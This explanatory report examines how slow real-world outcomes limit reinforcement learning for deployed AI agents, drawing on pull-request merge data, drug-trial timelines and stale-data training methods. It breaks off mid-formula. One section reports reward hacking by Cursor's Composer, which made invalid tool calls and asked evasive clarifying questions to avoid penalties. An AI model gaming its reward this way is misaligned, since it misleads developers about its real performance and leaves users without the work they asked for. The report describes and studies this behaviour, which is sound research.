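# How slow real-world feedback limits AI systems that learn from experience

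## What it means to learn from outcomes that arrive late

An AI agent is a program, today usually a large language model with access to software tools, that works through a task by taking a series of actions, such as editing a file, running a command or sending a message. Developers improve agents partly through reinforcement learning (RL), in which the agent attempts a task, receives a score and is then adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A program can score a mathematics exercise instantly by comparing the agent's answer with the correct one. But when the task is to win a customer, treat a patient or alter software that people rely on, the result that matters may arrive weeks or months after the agent acted. That result is the task's outcome, and the clock time between an action and the moment its outcome becomes known is the feedback latency. Unless developers find a way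 around this delay, an agent that learns from real work can improve only as fast as its outcomes arrive.

### Policy, reward, episode, update

In the introduction to their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) describe the method as learning what to do in each situation to collect as much reward as possible, without being told the right action. They name trial-and-error search and delayed reward as its two distinguishing features, so delay is part of the definition of the problem.

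The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. In a language-model agent it consists of the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, together with the instructions the developer supplies. The reward is a single number that reaches the agent from outside and that it cannot set for itself. An episode is one complete attempt with a beginning and an end, such as a game of chess or a sales deal from first contact to signature or refusal. Adding up the rewards of an episode gives its return:

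G = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T

where T is the last step. In many tasks every term except the last is zero. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a later chapter of the same textbook, uses chess as an example: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. The chapter advises against paying the agent for captured pieces along the way, because it might learn to capture pieces and lose the game.

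Learning happens in the update, when a training algorithm changes the weights in the light of the return. One common form is

change in weights = α × (G − b) × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more likely. The baseline b is the average return of comparable attempts, and α is a small step size. The update makes an attempt's actions more likely if its return is above the baseline and less likely if it is below. In this simple form, the update pushes all the actions of an episode the same way, good or bad, so it takes many episodes to tell which ones were useful. The update also depends on the return G, so nobody can compute it until the return is known or they have an estimate to use instead. One such estimate is a value function, which is a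 learned prediction of the reward still to come from the present situation.

Neither formula accounts for how much real time passes. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* explains that time steps need not be fixed intervals of real time and can be any successive stages of a decision. A game of forty moves and a sale of forty messages therefore have the same length in the theory, although a computer can finish the game in seconds and the sale takes three months. Real work often involves both a long series of decisions, which makes it hard to tell which one mattered, and a long wait for the outcome. A method that helps with one of these problems may do nothing for the other.

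### Simulated tasks and real ones

In simulated RL, developers build environments that score attempts automatically and can run many times in parallel. One well-documented example is R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that the developers trained its first version, R1-Zero, using only fixed rules that checked whether the answer matched, the code ran correctly and the output had the required format. They avoided scoring with a second neural network because, in long training runs, a model tends to find and exploit such a network's mistakes. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the R1-Zero run took about 198 hours (a little over eight days) on 512 graphics processors, and the run for R1 itself took about 80 hours. The R1-Zero run spent that time on computation, not on waiting for real-world outcomes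 such as a customer's decision or a patient's recovery.

Deployment learning is improvement from the results of work that a model does for real users or in the physical world. It can be fast. *Real-time RL for Composer* describes how Cursor, a company that sells an AI coding tool, turns users' interactions with its model Composer into a training signal and produces a new checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) every five hours. Cursor does this because a coding agent's environment includes the person directing it, who is much harder to simulate than the computer. Training on real users avoids the errors that a simulated user would introduce. But such a system can only use signals that users give quickly. No data pipeline can reveal within five hours whether the code will still be running half a year later.

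### Where the time goes

The interval between deploying one version of a model and deploying the next version that has learned from its outcomes is the cycle time. It has four parts:

cycle time = doing the task + waiting for the outcome + retraining + checking and releasing the new version

A pull request, which is a proposed change to a shared body of code, can get feedback minutes, days or months after an agent writes it. Writing the change is quick. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, cites benchmark measurements in which coding agents averaged between 6.7 and 17.7 minutes a task, depending on the model and how long it reasoned. Automated tests then run in minutes. Over the next hours or days, a human reviewer asks for corrections or approves the change, and somebody merges it into the product. Months later, a colleague may discover that the change slows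 the system under heavy load, and revert it.

If the outcome is a merged change that stays in use, then the test result, the approval and the merge itself are all proxy signals, early measurements that stand in for an outcome not yet known. Each comes later than the one before it and gives more information about what the developer wanted. A revert happens on a particular date, but success is only the absence of a revert, so no event confirms it. Someone has to decide how long a change must survive to count as good, whether thirty days or a year. That choice sets the feedback latency, so a stricter standard means a longer wait.

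The developer then retrains the model and, before releasing it, checks that the new version has not become unsafe or worse at something else. Simulated RL needs almost no such checks between updates, because the updated policy can start its next batch of attempts immediately and no customer uses it until the whole run is over. In deployment learning, customers use every new version that gathers experience, so each one must be checked first. Retraining and release can easily take up most of the cycle for a coding agent that learns from test results, but they are a very small part of it for one that learns from whether its code goes a year without being reverted.

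### A sales agent

In an invented example, a company runs 10,000 copies of a sales agent, all with the same weights. Each copy handles five deals a quarter, so together they handle 50,000. Customers decide about 90 days after first contact, and the agents win 10% of the deals, or 5,000 a quarter.

Suppose the company deploys a version on 1 January and every copy opens its five deals that day. The customers decide around 1 April. If retraining and checks take a week, the next version starts work on 8 April, and the company learns in early July whether it sells better. The company therefore can't correct a mistake in how the January version opens conversations until April, or confirm the correction until July. Faster hardware helps very little, because with 80 hours of retraining, as for R1, the wait for customers would still be 27 times as long.

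In this case, doing the task and waiting for the outcome overlap. The agent may spend a total of a few hours of computation on a deal, spread over three months in which it mostly waits for replies. The latency also differs between actions. The opening message has a latency of 90 days and a discount offered near the end has perhaps a week, although both affect the same yes-or-no outcome.

A single copy would learn almost nothing on its own. If each deal has an independent 10% chance of being won, a copy has a 0.9⁵, or 59%, chance of losing all five. In an ordinary quarter, then, about 5,900 of the 10,000 copies would win nothing by chance alone. Sutton and Barto note that when results are partly random, an agent must try each action many times to estimate its expected reward reliably. At five deals a quarter, one copy would need years to do that, but the 10,000 copies together would have enough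 trials by April if the company pools their records.

### How the question arose

In 1961, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described half of the problem, known as credit assignment. A game of chess ends in a clear success or failure, but the result depends on a vast number of internal decisions, and a learning machine must somehow divide the credit among them. If a task involves a million decisions, the machine could give each a millionth of the credit, but Minsky thought this would work only where the decisions were largely independent, and that machines built this way were weak problem solvers. He agreed with Allen Newell, another AI pioneer, who doubted that "win, lose or draw" carried enough information for a machine to learn anything in the time available, and who wanted to reward subgoals as the machine reached them.

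Minsky's cautionary example was a program by R. M. Friedberg that generated random 64-instruction programs for a very simple simulated computer. After each success, it strengthened the individual instructions in the successful program. Friedberg's program learned to solve some extremely simple problems, but it took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Delay did not cause this failure, since each result was available as soon as the generated program had run. The method failed because it credited single instructions for what only groups of them could achieve. Slow feedback makes it even harder to assign credit correctly.

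Long delays became a concern in RL when people tried to use it outside games. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) lists nine obstacles that kept RL from working as well on real systems as it did in simulators. Three of them bear directly on slow outcomes: large or unknown delays, learning from fixed logs of what an earlier controller did, and learning from few samples because the real system is slow, fragile or expensive to run. The paper notes that rewards in online advertising and drug therapies can arrive months later, and that a recommender system may take weeks to show what a user thought of a suggestion. It also describes the basic loop of deployment learning, in which the developer trains a first policy on the existing controller's logs, runs it on the real system for a while, collects the results, trains a second policy on the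 new data, possibly along with older data, and repeats.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, writing with robots and cooling plants in mind, pointed out that there is often only one instance of the real system, which rules out the hundreds or thousands of parallel environments common in research. That assumption fits language-model agents badly, because a software agent can have as many copies as its owner can pay for and find work for. They also noted that a real task will not run faster than real time, and this still holds for software agents, since running 10,000 copies of a sales agent does not make any one customer decide sooner.

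Dulac-Arnold and a larger group later tested delay in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020), holding rewards back by up to 100 time steps. Performance fell as the delays grew. They suggested that the agent may still be fairly robust to late rewards because training can credit a reward to the action that earned it, even after a long gap. This is mildly encouraging for long chains of decisions, but it has little bearing on long waits in real time, because a hundred simulated steps pass quickly.

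*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, an essay by two prominent RL researchers (Silver and Sutton, 2025), brought this issue into the debate about AI progress. Silver and Sutton argue that language models learn mostly from human prejudgement, in which an expert rates an answer before anyone has acted on it, and that an agent trained this way cannot discover a strategy the expert fails to appreciate. They want agents to learn instead from grounded rewards, which are signals that arise from the consequences of the agent's actions, such as profit, sales, exam results and carbon dioxide levels. Their agents would pursue goals over months or years in one continuing stream of experience. For example, a health assistant might follow a person's sleep and activity for many months, and some of its steps could serve the goal even if they brought no benefit, or some harm, in the short term.

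The essay's precedents come largely from settings where feedback arrives without delay. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof-checking program. Silver and Sutton concede that the earlier generation of RL agents, which excelled at Go and StarCraft, never moved from simulation to open-ended reality. They think that agents able to act in the real world, combined with today's RL methods, will now do so. They discuss the time this learning takes only briefly, near the end, among the possible safety benefits. Progress that depends on physical experience, they write, can go no faster than people or machines can carry out actions and observe the results; a new drug still needs trials, however well an AI designed it. They say this may be a "natural brake" on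 AI self-improvement, but they do not estimate how much it would slow it, and the drug trial is their only example. Silver has since gone on to lead Ineffable Intelligence, a company guided by the essay, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by its investor Sequoia Capital.

How much slow feedback limits an AI system depends on three questions, which the sales agent illustrates. The first is how much parallel work can make up for a long delay, and what must still happen one round after another. The agent's 50,000 deals run side by side, so the company waits only one quarter for all the results. The second is whether the company can tell which messages and prices earned the 5,000 wins, or whether those customers would have bought anyway. The third is how fast gains compound when each round takes a quarter, if every round leaves the agent somewhat better. The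 idea that slow feedback is a natural brake depends on the answers, as does the opposite expectation, shared by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and others, that a model pooling the experience of all its copies could improve very quickly.

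## How long outcomes take in software, business and science

Software has the best records of how long outcomes take, because GitHub, the website where most open-source projects keep their code, logs when every pull request opens, merges or closes. Sales, experiments and clinical trials mostly take longer, and fewer people have timed them.

### From pull request to merge

*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) introduced AIDev, a dataset of 456,535 pull requests that five coding agents opened on GitHub. The paper compares 7,122 of them, all from projects with more than 500 stars (user bookmarks), with 6,628 that people wrote for the same projects. Project maintainers accepted 76.8% of the human pull requests, and the median time from opening to acceptance was 3.9 hours. They accepted 65.3% of those from OpenAI's Codex, with a median of 0.3 hours, 48.9% from Devin,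 with a median of 2.2 hours, and 38.2% from GitHub's Copilot, with a median of 17.2 hours. Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code each had slightly over half accepted, with medians of 2.4 and 6.9 hours respectively.

The 18-minute figure for Codex probably makes it look faster than it is. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) point out in *Will It Survive?* that a developer who uses Codex starts the task and reviews the result before opening the pull request. Developers therefore do some of the deciding before GitHub starts timing, and the work they discard is never counted.

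Acceptances and rejections also take different amounts of time. The median rejection took 93.9 hours for Devin's pull requests and 27.6 hours for human ones. A system retrained on the results available after one day would learn from most of Devin's successes but fewer than half of its failures, so it would overestimate the quality of Devin's work. The bias is reversed for Copilot, whose median rejection took 4.6 hours. About 30% of Copilot's pull requests were still open when the dataset closed, and the medians exclude them.

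Merge rates depend heavily on which pull requests a study leaves out. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) used a larger AIDev sample of 33,596 pull requests and found that maintainers had merged 43.0% of Copilot's and 82.6% of Codex's. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) started from a sample of the same size but kept only closed pull requests that somebody other than the creator had reviewed or commented on, and only in projects with permissive licences. Among those, maintainers had merged 68.0% of Copilot's. Merge rates also depend on the kind of work. Across agents, maintainers merged 84% of documentation changes but only 55% of performance improvements.

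*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding by Peralta and colleagues that only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests reflected a clear failure by the agent. A developer who trained an agent to avoid everything maintainers rejected would therefore penalise a good deal of acceptable work.

Merges have slowed as people have started to check agents' work. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) tracked a set of public projects over time in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. The median agent pull request took roughly 20 minutes to merge in May 2025 and two to three hours by early 2026, while human pull requests went from about five hours to eight. Over the same months, the share of merged agent pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% to roughly 12%, slightly below the human figure of 14%. Part of the early speed probably came from skipping review, and a learning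 system can learn very little from a merge that nobody examined. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found a similar pattern in pull requests that people wrote with AI help. Those that were merged took between 0.18 and 1.03 days on average, depending on the contributor's standing in the project, and 79% of them received no outside review or comment.

### After the merge

The quality of the code becomes clear later, if at all. Rahman and colleagues tracked 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests until the end of 2025, so developers had at least five months to change each line. By then, developers had changed or deleted 34.5% of the lines written by humans, 38.0% of those written by Devin, and 24.1% of those written by the four other agents, with each pull request weighted equally. The lines that were changed or deleted had lasted a median of 40 days. Most lines were not changed during the study,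 and only about a third of the changes were bug fixes, so a change does not necessarily mean the original code was wrong.

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, looked separately at bug fixes in 182 projects. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the lines written by AI agents and 2.7% of those written by humans. The fixes were most frequent in the first few weeks. Xia and Miller estimate that agents' code needs corrective work, mostly bug fixes, at a rate 49% higher than human code, with a plausible range of 5% to 112%.

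Rahman and colleagues, by contrast, found that agents' code was changed no sooner than human code and for much the same reasons. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) compares such studies and shows that some tracked lines, while others tracked files, commits (saved sets of changes) or whole pull requests. Rahman and colleagues also found that agents' lines last longer, but this result is not statistically significant if every line counts equally, because a few huge pull requests then dominate. So it is unsettled whether agents' code is more fragile. Even after half a year, bug fixes have touched only about one in 25 lines written by agents, which is a more useful result for feedback latency.

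Serious software defects can take months or years to fix. *SoK* (2026), a survey of bugs in operating-system kernels (the core programs that control a computer's hardware), measured the time from a bug's first observed crash to its fix. The median was 35 days, but the mean was 138 because 13% of bugs took more than a year and the slowest took 7.5 years. These figures exclude unfixed bugs, so they understate the wait. Bugs that make the system hang took a median of 111 days, compared with 15 for data races, in which two parts of a program interfere with each other's use of memory. The survey links the slow cases to symptoms that appear far from their cause.

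A bug can also sit unnoticed before it causes its first crash. *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (2023) cites a large study by Li and Paxson in which security bugs had a median life of 438 days from introduction to repair. Repairs can be slow even after someone reports the flaw. In two open-source projects, Hadoop and the web server httpd, *OSS Myths and Facts* (2024) found a median of about 87 days to fix a vulnerability, and one httpd flaw took 1,842 days. An agent learning from whether its code had opened a security hole would typically have to wait more than a year to find out.

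### Human review when output doubles

Most of the delay before code is merged is time spent waiting for people, and agents that write more code give those people more to do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied this at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within twelve months by using AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so the researchers treat the results as an upper bound on what a typical firm would see.

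They compared each developer's monthly output before and after starting to use AI, relative to colleagues whose AI use did not change that month. Average output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, but only part of that increase was due to AI. Using their preferred model, they estimate that AI raised a developer's output by about 12% at first and 46% at the level of use reached by April 2026. Developers chose when to start using AI, and two stricter methods gave smaller and less certain effects.

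The company's quality figures changed little. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly. In the 7 or 14 days after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss damage that takes longer to appear. The 14-day window is shorter than the 35-day median for kernel bugs.

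Reviewing did change. The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with at least one written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI bots rose from 19% to 84%. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, and handled the extra load by approving more of them without comment.

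For a system that learns from its reviewers, expert feedback therefore grew roughly in line with the number of experts, far more slowly than the code. It also took longer to arrive. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a written human review took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The equivalent figure for all pull requests later fell, but only because more of them bypassed the queue. A developer who looked at the company's average might conclude that feedback had sped up, even though the most informative kind had become slower and scarcer relative to the amount of code.

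### Longer tasks start the clock later

The wait for an outcome includes the time an agent takes to produce something that can be judged. In mid-2025 this time hardly mattered for coding agents, since *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* found that Copilot finished half its jobs within 12.8 minutes and three quarters within 18.5. If an agent works for 15 minutes and a maintainer decides four hours later, the work makes up about 6% of the total wait. If the job takes five days and the review still takes four hours, the work makes up 97%.

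The four hours would probably grow too, because the reviewer has more to read when the change is bigger. As with the sales agent's opening message, the delay is longest for the earliest choices. A bad design decision made on Monday morning isn't corrected until the following week, unless someone inspects the unfinished work. Each copy of the agent also finishes fewer tasks in a month, so it produces fewer outcomes to learn from. Feedback latency can therefore rise as agents take on longer work, even if every reviewer, customer and laboratory works as fast as it does now.

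### Training runs, experiments, trials and sales

In machine-learning research, people often wait for a computer to finish its work. Comparing two versions of DeepSeek's R1-Zero method at full scale would take two eight-day runs, which could happen at the same time with enough processors. Researchers can also watch the score during training and stop a run that is clearly failing, which a sales manager or a doctor can do much less often.

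Waiting times are harder to shorten in biology. *E. coli* bacteria can divide about every 20 minutes in good conditions, while human cells in a dish commonly need about a day. An experiment that requires ten doublings therefore takes a little over three hours with *E. coli* and about ten days with human cells, no matter how skilled the person or program that designed it. When OpenAI's GPT-5 designed experiments for an automated laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, it had to wait for each round of reactions to finish before it could use the results in the next.

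Clinical trials are the extreme case. A new drug is normally tested in three phases: phase I mainly tests safety in a small group, phase II looks for signs that the drug works, and phase III tests it on many more patients. According to data from 2011 to 2020 in *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*, successful drugs took about 10.5 years from the start of phase I to approval: 2.3 years for phase I, 3.6 for phase II, 3.3 for phase III and 1.3 for regulatory review. Study length varies widely by disease. *Pipeline progress and portfolio management of the top 30 pharma companies* found that the average study lasted 3.9 years in the group that includes cancer drugs and 1.1 years for drugs that treat the sensory organs. *Trends in clinical trials for articular cartilage repair by cell therapy* gives medians of 24, 36 and 41 months for the three phases in that field.

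Some clinical trials never produce a result. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* reports that sponsors completed 91.4% of phase I trials, 81.1% of phase II and 84.9% of phase III. For cancer drugs, they completed 73.9% of trials across all phases. An AI system that proposed cancer drugs and learned from their trials would have to decide how to interpret the roughly one quarter that sponsors did not complete, because a sponsor may abandon a trial for lack of money as well as because the drug works poorly.

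A fixed schedule often determines how long researchers wait for a decision on a scientific paper. In recent years, researchers have submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in May and received decisions in September. A reviewer may need only a day or so to read a paper, but finishing early does not bring the decision forward. Acceptance also does not confirm a finding. Another group has to repeat the work to do that, and often nobody does.

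The evidence on how long outcomes take is weakest for business sales. Many published figures come from companies that sell software to sales teams and count their own customers' deals. The 90 days in the sales-agent example is therefore an assumption, chosen as a plausible round number. Some real deals would take longer, because some buyers cannot sign until their next budget year. If this were true of a fifth of the 5,000 customers who eventually buy, the company would count 4,000 wins on 1 April. If it retrained the agent that week with every unsigned deal marked as lost, the agent would learn to avoid what it had done in 1,000 conversations that later led to sales.

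### Which delays could shrink

The table lists the measured delays. The first signal is the earliest sign of how the work is going, and the decisive outcome is the event that the study timed.

| Task | First signal | Decisive outcome | Typical delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human pull request, popular projects | Automated tests, in minutes | Merge or rejection | Median 3.9 hours to merge, 27.6 to rejection | *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* |
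| Agent pull request, same projects, mid-2025 | Automated tests, in minutes | Merge | Medians from 0.3 hours (Codex) to 17.2 (Copilot) | *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* |
| Agent pull request, public projects, early 2026 | Automated tests, in minutes | Merge | Median 2–3 hours | Agarwal and colleagues |
| Company pull request with written human review, 2026 | Review bot's comment, in seconds | Merge | Slowest tenth: about 73 hours or more | He and colleagues |
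| Merged code | Merge | Later change to the line | Median 40 days among changed lines | Rahman and colleagues |
| Kernel bug | First crash | Fix | Median 35 days, mean 138; 13% over a year | *SoK* |
| Security bug | Discovery of the flaw | Repair | Median 438 days after introduction | *What Happens When We Fuzz?* |
| Training run for a reasoning model | Scores during the run | Finished model | 198 hours (R1-Zero) | *DeepSeek-R1* |
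| New drug | Phase I results, after 2.3 years | Approval | 10.5 years, successful drugs only | *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* |

Better tools or organisation could remove some of this waiting. A pull request sits in a queue until a reviewer is free, a paper waits for the conference's announcement date, and a finished trial waits for the regulator. Other delays are inherent in the process. Cells take time to divide, and doctors must follow patients for two years to learn whether they survive that long.

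Automation has probably removed much of the wait for bugs to be found. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service, feeds unusual inputs to open-source programs to make them fail. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (2021) found that it detected new faults a median of five days after they entered the code. That figure is not directly comparable with the 438 days for security bugs, which also include the time to repair, and the service catches only faults that such inputs can trigger. Repair has been harder to speed up. In the *SoK* data, the median time from crash to fix settled at 15 to 25 days in 2019 and stayed there for six years, although the tools for finding bugs kept improving. A delay that an organisation could in principle shorten may last as long as the people who must act are busy with other work.

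Most long waits include both kinds of delay. Suppose a phase III trial takes 18 months to recruit its patients and then follows the last of them for 24 months. Software that halved the recruitment time would shorten the trial from 42 months to 33, but even instant recruitment would still leave 24 months of follow-up. Approving a successful drug on the day of application would shorten its 10.5-year path by only 12%.

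The sales agent faces the same limit. It can answer a customer's question in seconds and draft a contract overnight, which removes any part of the 90 days caused by slow salespeople. But it can't hold the customer's internal meetings or change when the budget year starts. If it handles many more deals at once, the lawyers and finance staff who approve contracts may have a backlog like the code reviewers'.

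## Updating a deployed model before its data go stale

A company whose agent waits 90 days for an outcome has to decide whether to keep updating the model in the meantime. If it leaves the model unchanged, the results will come from the model it is still using, but customers will have spent those 90 days dealing with uncorrected mistakes. If it updates the model from other sources, such as simulated RL, the results will come from a version it has since replaced. RL researchers call data on-policy if they come from the version now being trained and off-policy if they come from another version, so on-policy data go stale as the model changes.

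### Cursor's five-hour loop

One way to avoid stale data is to finish the whole cycle before the model has changed. The best-documented example is Cursor's five-hour loop for Composer, which Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* in March 2026. Cursor's software records how people respond to Composer's work in their editors. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from interactions with the current checkpoint and turns the responses into rewards, which the training system uses to calculate a change to all the weights. Cursor then tests the new checkpoint, including on its own benchmark, CursorBench, to check that it has not become significantly worse at anything. If it passes, Cursor releases it and starts collecting again.

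Composer usually gets a user's reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit, so gathering enough data, retraining and testing probably take up most of the five hours. Jackson and colleagues want this speed because it keeps the data on-policy, or nearly so. Even with such data, the reward is so noisy that they need large batches to see any progress. They expect off-policy data to make learning harder and to increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Suppose a version of Composer asks too few questions, and users reward it when it asks more. Applying those reactions to a later version that already asks enough would make it ask too many.

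Cursor checked the results with A/B tests, which give different users different versions at the same time. For Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response latency fell by 10.3%. These are the company's own figures, published without base rates or margins of error, so nobody outside Cursor can tell how much of the two small quality gains is due to chance. Both gains also measure users' early reactions, which are a proxy for code quality.

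The loop also taught Composer to exploit mistakes in the scoring, which researchers call reward hacking. Cursor at first discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Part of the reward also depended on the edits Composer made, so it received no penalty for code it did not write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, and the share of responses containing an edit began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through routine monitoring and changed the reward function.

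Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with among real users than in a simulated test, because people who want their work done will complain. This is plausible for tricks that a user notices within the hour, but complaints would help much less against one that damaged the code six months later.

Cursor expects agents to work on longer tasks in the background and perhaps get feedback from the user only every few hours or less often. Feedback would be rarer but clearer, because the user would judge a finished result instead of a single edit. Cursor is adapting its training loop to this, but less frequent feedback makes it harder to gather a large batch before the model changes.

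Other companies have slower loops. In *Scaling up Continual Learning*, Malde (2026) describes the current stage as pseudo-continual because data arrive continuously but developers still train in offline batches and then upload the new model. Malde founded Trajectory, which sells tools for this kind of learning, so he has little reason to understate what it can do. He warns that data collected online may no longer be on-policy by the time developers train on them.

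### Correcting for an older policy

The standard way to use off-policy data is to weight each action by the importance ratio:

ρ = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

Data from an old policy can be used to evaluate a new one by weighting each action by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Suppose the January version of the sales agent offered a discount in 20% of its opening messages and the current version does so in 10%. A January deal that opened with a discount then has a weight of 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, and one that opened without a discount has a weight of 0.9/0.8 = 1.125. The weighted January deals have the current version's mix of openings, so their average return estimates how the current version would do. The method fails if the new version uses an action that the old one never tried, because the old data contain no examples of that action to reweight.

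A whole deal involves many actions, and its weight is the product of all their ratios:

W = ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρ_T

This product becomes unstable as T grows. Suppose each choice is between two phrasings that the old version used equally often, and that the new version uses 55% and 45% of the time. Each ratio is then 1.1 or 0.9. Over many choices, a few deals happen to collect many ratios of 1.1 and get enormous weights, while most get weights near zero. A common approximation of the equivalent number of on-policy deals is the number of weighted deals divided by the average of W², which here is 1.01 to the power T. By this estimate, the company's 50,000 deals are equivalent to about 18,500 on-policy deals with 100 choices per deal, and to between two and three with 1,000.

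A language model makes a choice at every token, so a long sales conversation contains many thousands of choices. Common training methods such as GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) therefore use a separate ratio for each token instead of multiplying the ratios together. This keeps the weights from becoming extreme, but it is less exact because it ignores how earlier changes in the conversation affect which situations come up later.

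Developers also limit how much a single ratio can matter, which they call clipping. The training algorithm maximises

min( ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where A, the advantage, is how much better the attempt did than comparable ones, and clip replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2, once a token from a successful attempt has become 20% more likely than it was under the old policy, making it more likely still earns nothing, so that token stops affecting the update. The same happens when a token from a failed attempt has become 20% less likely. The algorithm can therefore make only modest changes on the strength of one batch. With stale data, however, many ratios are already outside the range before the update starts, so clipping discards some of what the data could teach.

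*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary clipping with two alternatives, one that computes a single ratio for the whole answer and one that caps a token's weight without removing it from the update. Both alternatives reached substantially higher final scores on mathematics problems. The study also found that training is sensitive to tiny errors in these ratios. The software that generates answers and the software that trains the model calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, even when the model's weights are identical. Calculating the model's last layer more precisely in both programs raised the estimated ceiling on the pass rate from 52% to 61%.

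### How old can the data be?

Several research groups have deliberately trained models on stale data, mostly because it speeds up simulated RL. In *AReaL*, Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025) had some processors generate attempts while others trained the model, so that neither set had to wait for the other. This cut training time for a model with 1.5 billion weights from 41 hours to 14.8. It also meant training on attempts by slightly older versions of the model, and the researchers limited how many training steps old an attempt could be.

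With fresh data, their model scored 42.0% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. With data up to eight steps old and the ordinary method, it scored 35.7%. Ordinary clipping measures change from the version that produced the data, so it holds the model close to an older, worse version. Fu and colleagues still used that version to weight the data, but they measured the clipping range from a recent version, which raised the score to 41.0%. With no limit on the data's age, the improved method reached only 36.9%. They ran each setting once, so small differences mean little, but the overall pattern is clear. Khatri and colleagues also settled on a limit of eight steps, after a much larger set of experiments.

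Other results suggest that how old the data can be depends heavily on the algorithm. In the *PipelineRL* (2025) experiments, conventional RL stayed stable for at most 32 updates per batch of attempts. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) reports that accuracy fell for every algorithm tested as updates per batch rose from 4 to 16. But Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *Prosperity Before Collapse*, trained six models on attempts at least 256 updates old. With GRPO, the average accuracy of a 4-billion-weight model on eight mathematics benchmarks fell from 50.7% with fresh data to 40.1%. With their method, M2PO, it was 51.3%, and M2PO's results for the other five models were also close to or above those of GRPO with fresh data.

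To find out why GRPO did so badly, Zheng and colleagues turned clipping off. Accuracy at first rose well above that of the clipped version, sometimes matching training on fresh data, and then collapsed. So clipping was discarding useful information from the old attempts. The tokens it removed were often words such as "thus" or "verify", at points where the model's predictions were uncertain and it had most to learn. M2PO instead calculates the average of (log ρ)² over the whole batch and drops the most extreme tokens until this average is below 0.04. For the largest model, this reduced the share of tokens dropped from 1.22% to 0.06%.

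All these experiments measure the age of data in updates or training steps, and their steps were short. Fu and colleagues ran 250 steps in 14.8 hours, or about three and a half minutes per step, so data eight steps old were less than half an hour old. An agent that released a checkpoint every five hours, as Composer does, would release 432 checkpoints before a 90-day outcome arrived. Even if each checkpoint contained only one update, that delay would exceed the range Zheng and colleagues tested.

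A company that trains its sales agent only once a quarter can start from the version that handled the deals, so its data are still on-policy even though they are 90 days old. Data become off-policy as the model changes, and how far it changes depends on both the number and the size of the updates. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off between the two in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, using two small Llama models. They varied how many updates passed before they refreshed the version generating the attempts. The largest stable step size fell roughly in inverse proportion to that number, so doubling the number of updates roughly halved the largest stable step size.

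If the same holds for deployed agents, a model can safely change by only a roughly fixed amount during one wait, and splitting that change into more updates doesn't help. That would seriously limit learning from slow outcomes while improving the model in other ways. But Song and colleagues used GRPO without any correction for stale data, and M2PO's results suggest that better algorithms can allow more change. Song and colleagues also found that a smaller step sometimes only postponed the collapse, so a long run of rising scores did not prove that training was stable.

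### Deals that are still open

In the stale-data experiments, the result of every attempt was known before the model trained on it. A sales company that retrains after a month doesn't yet know every result, because most of the people who will eventually buy haven't decided yet.

In the sales example, suppose that the delay before a win varies, following an exponential distribution with a mean of 90 days, and that customers who will never buy simply stop replying. The share of eventual wins visible after t days is

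1 − e^(−t/90)

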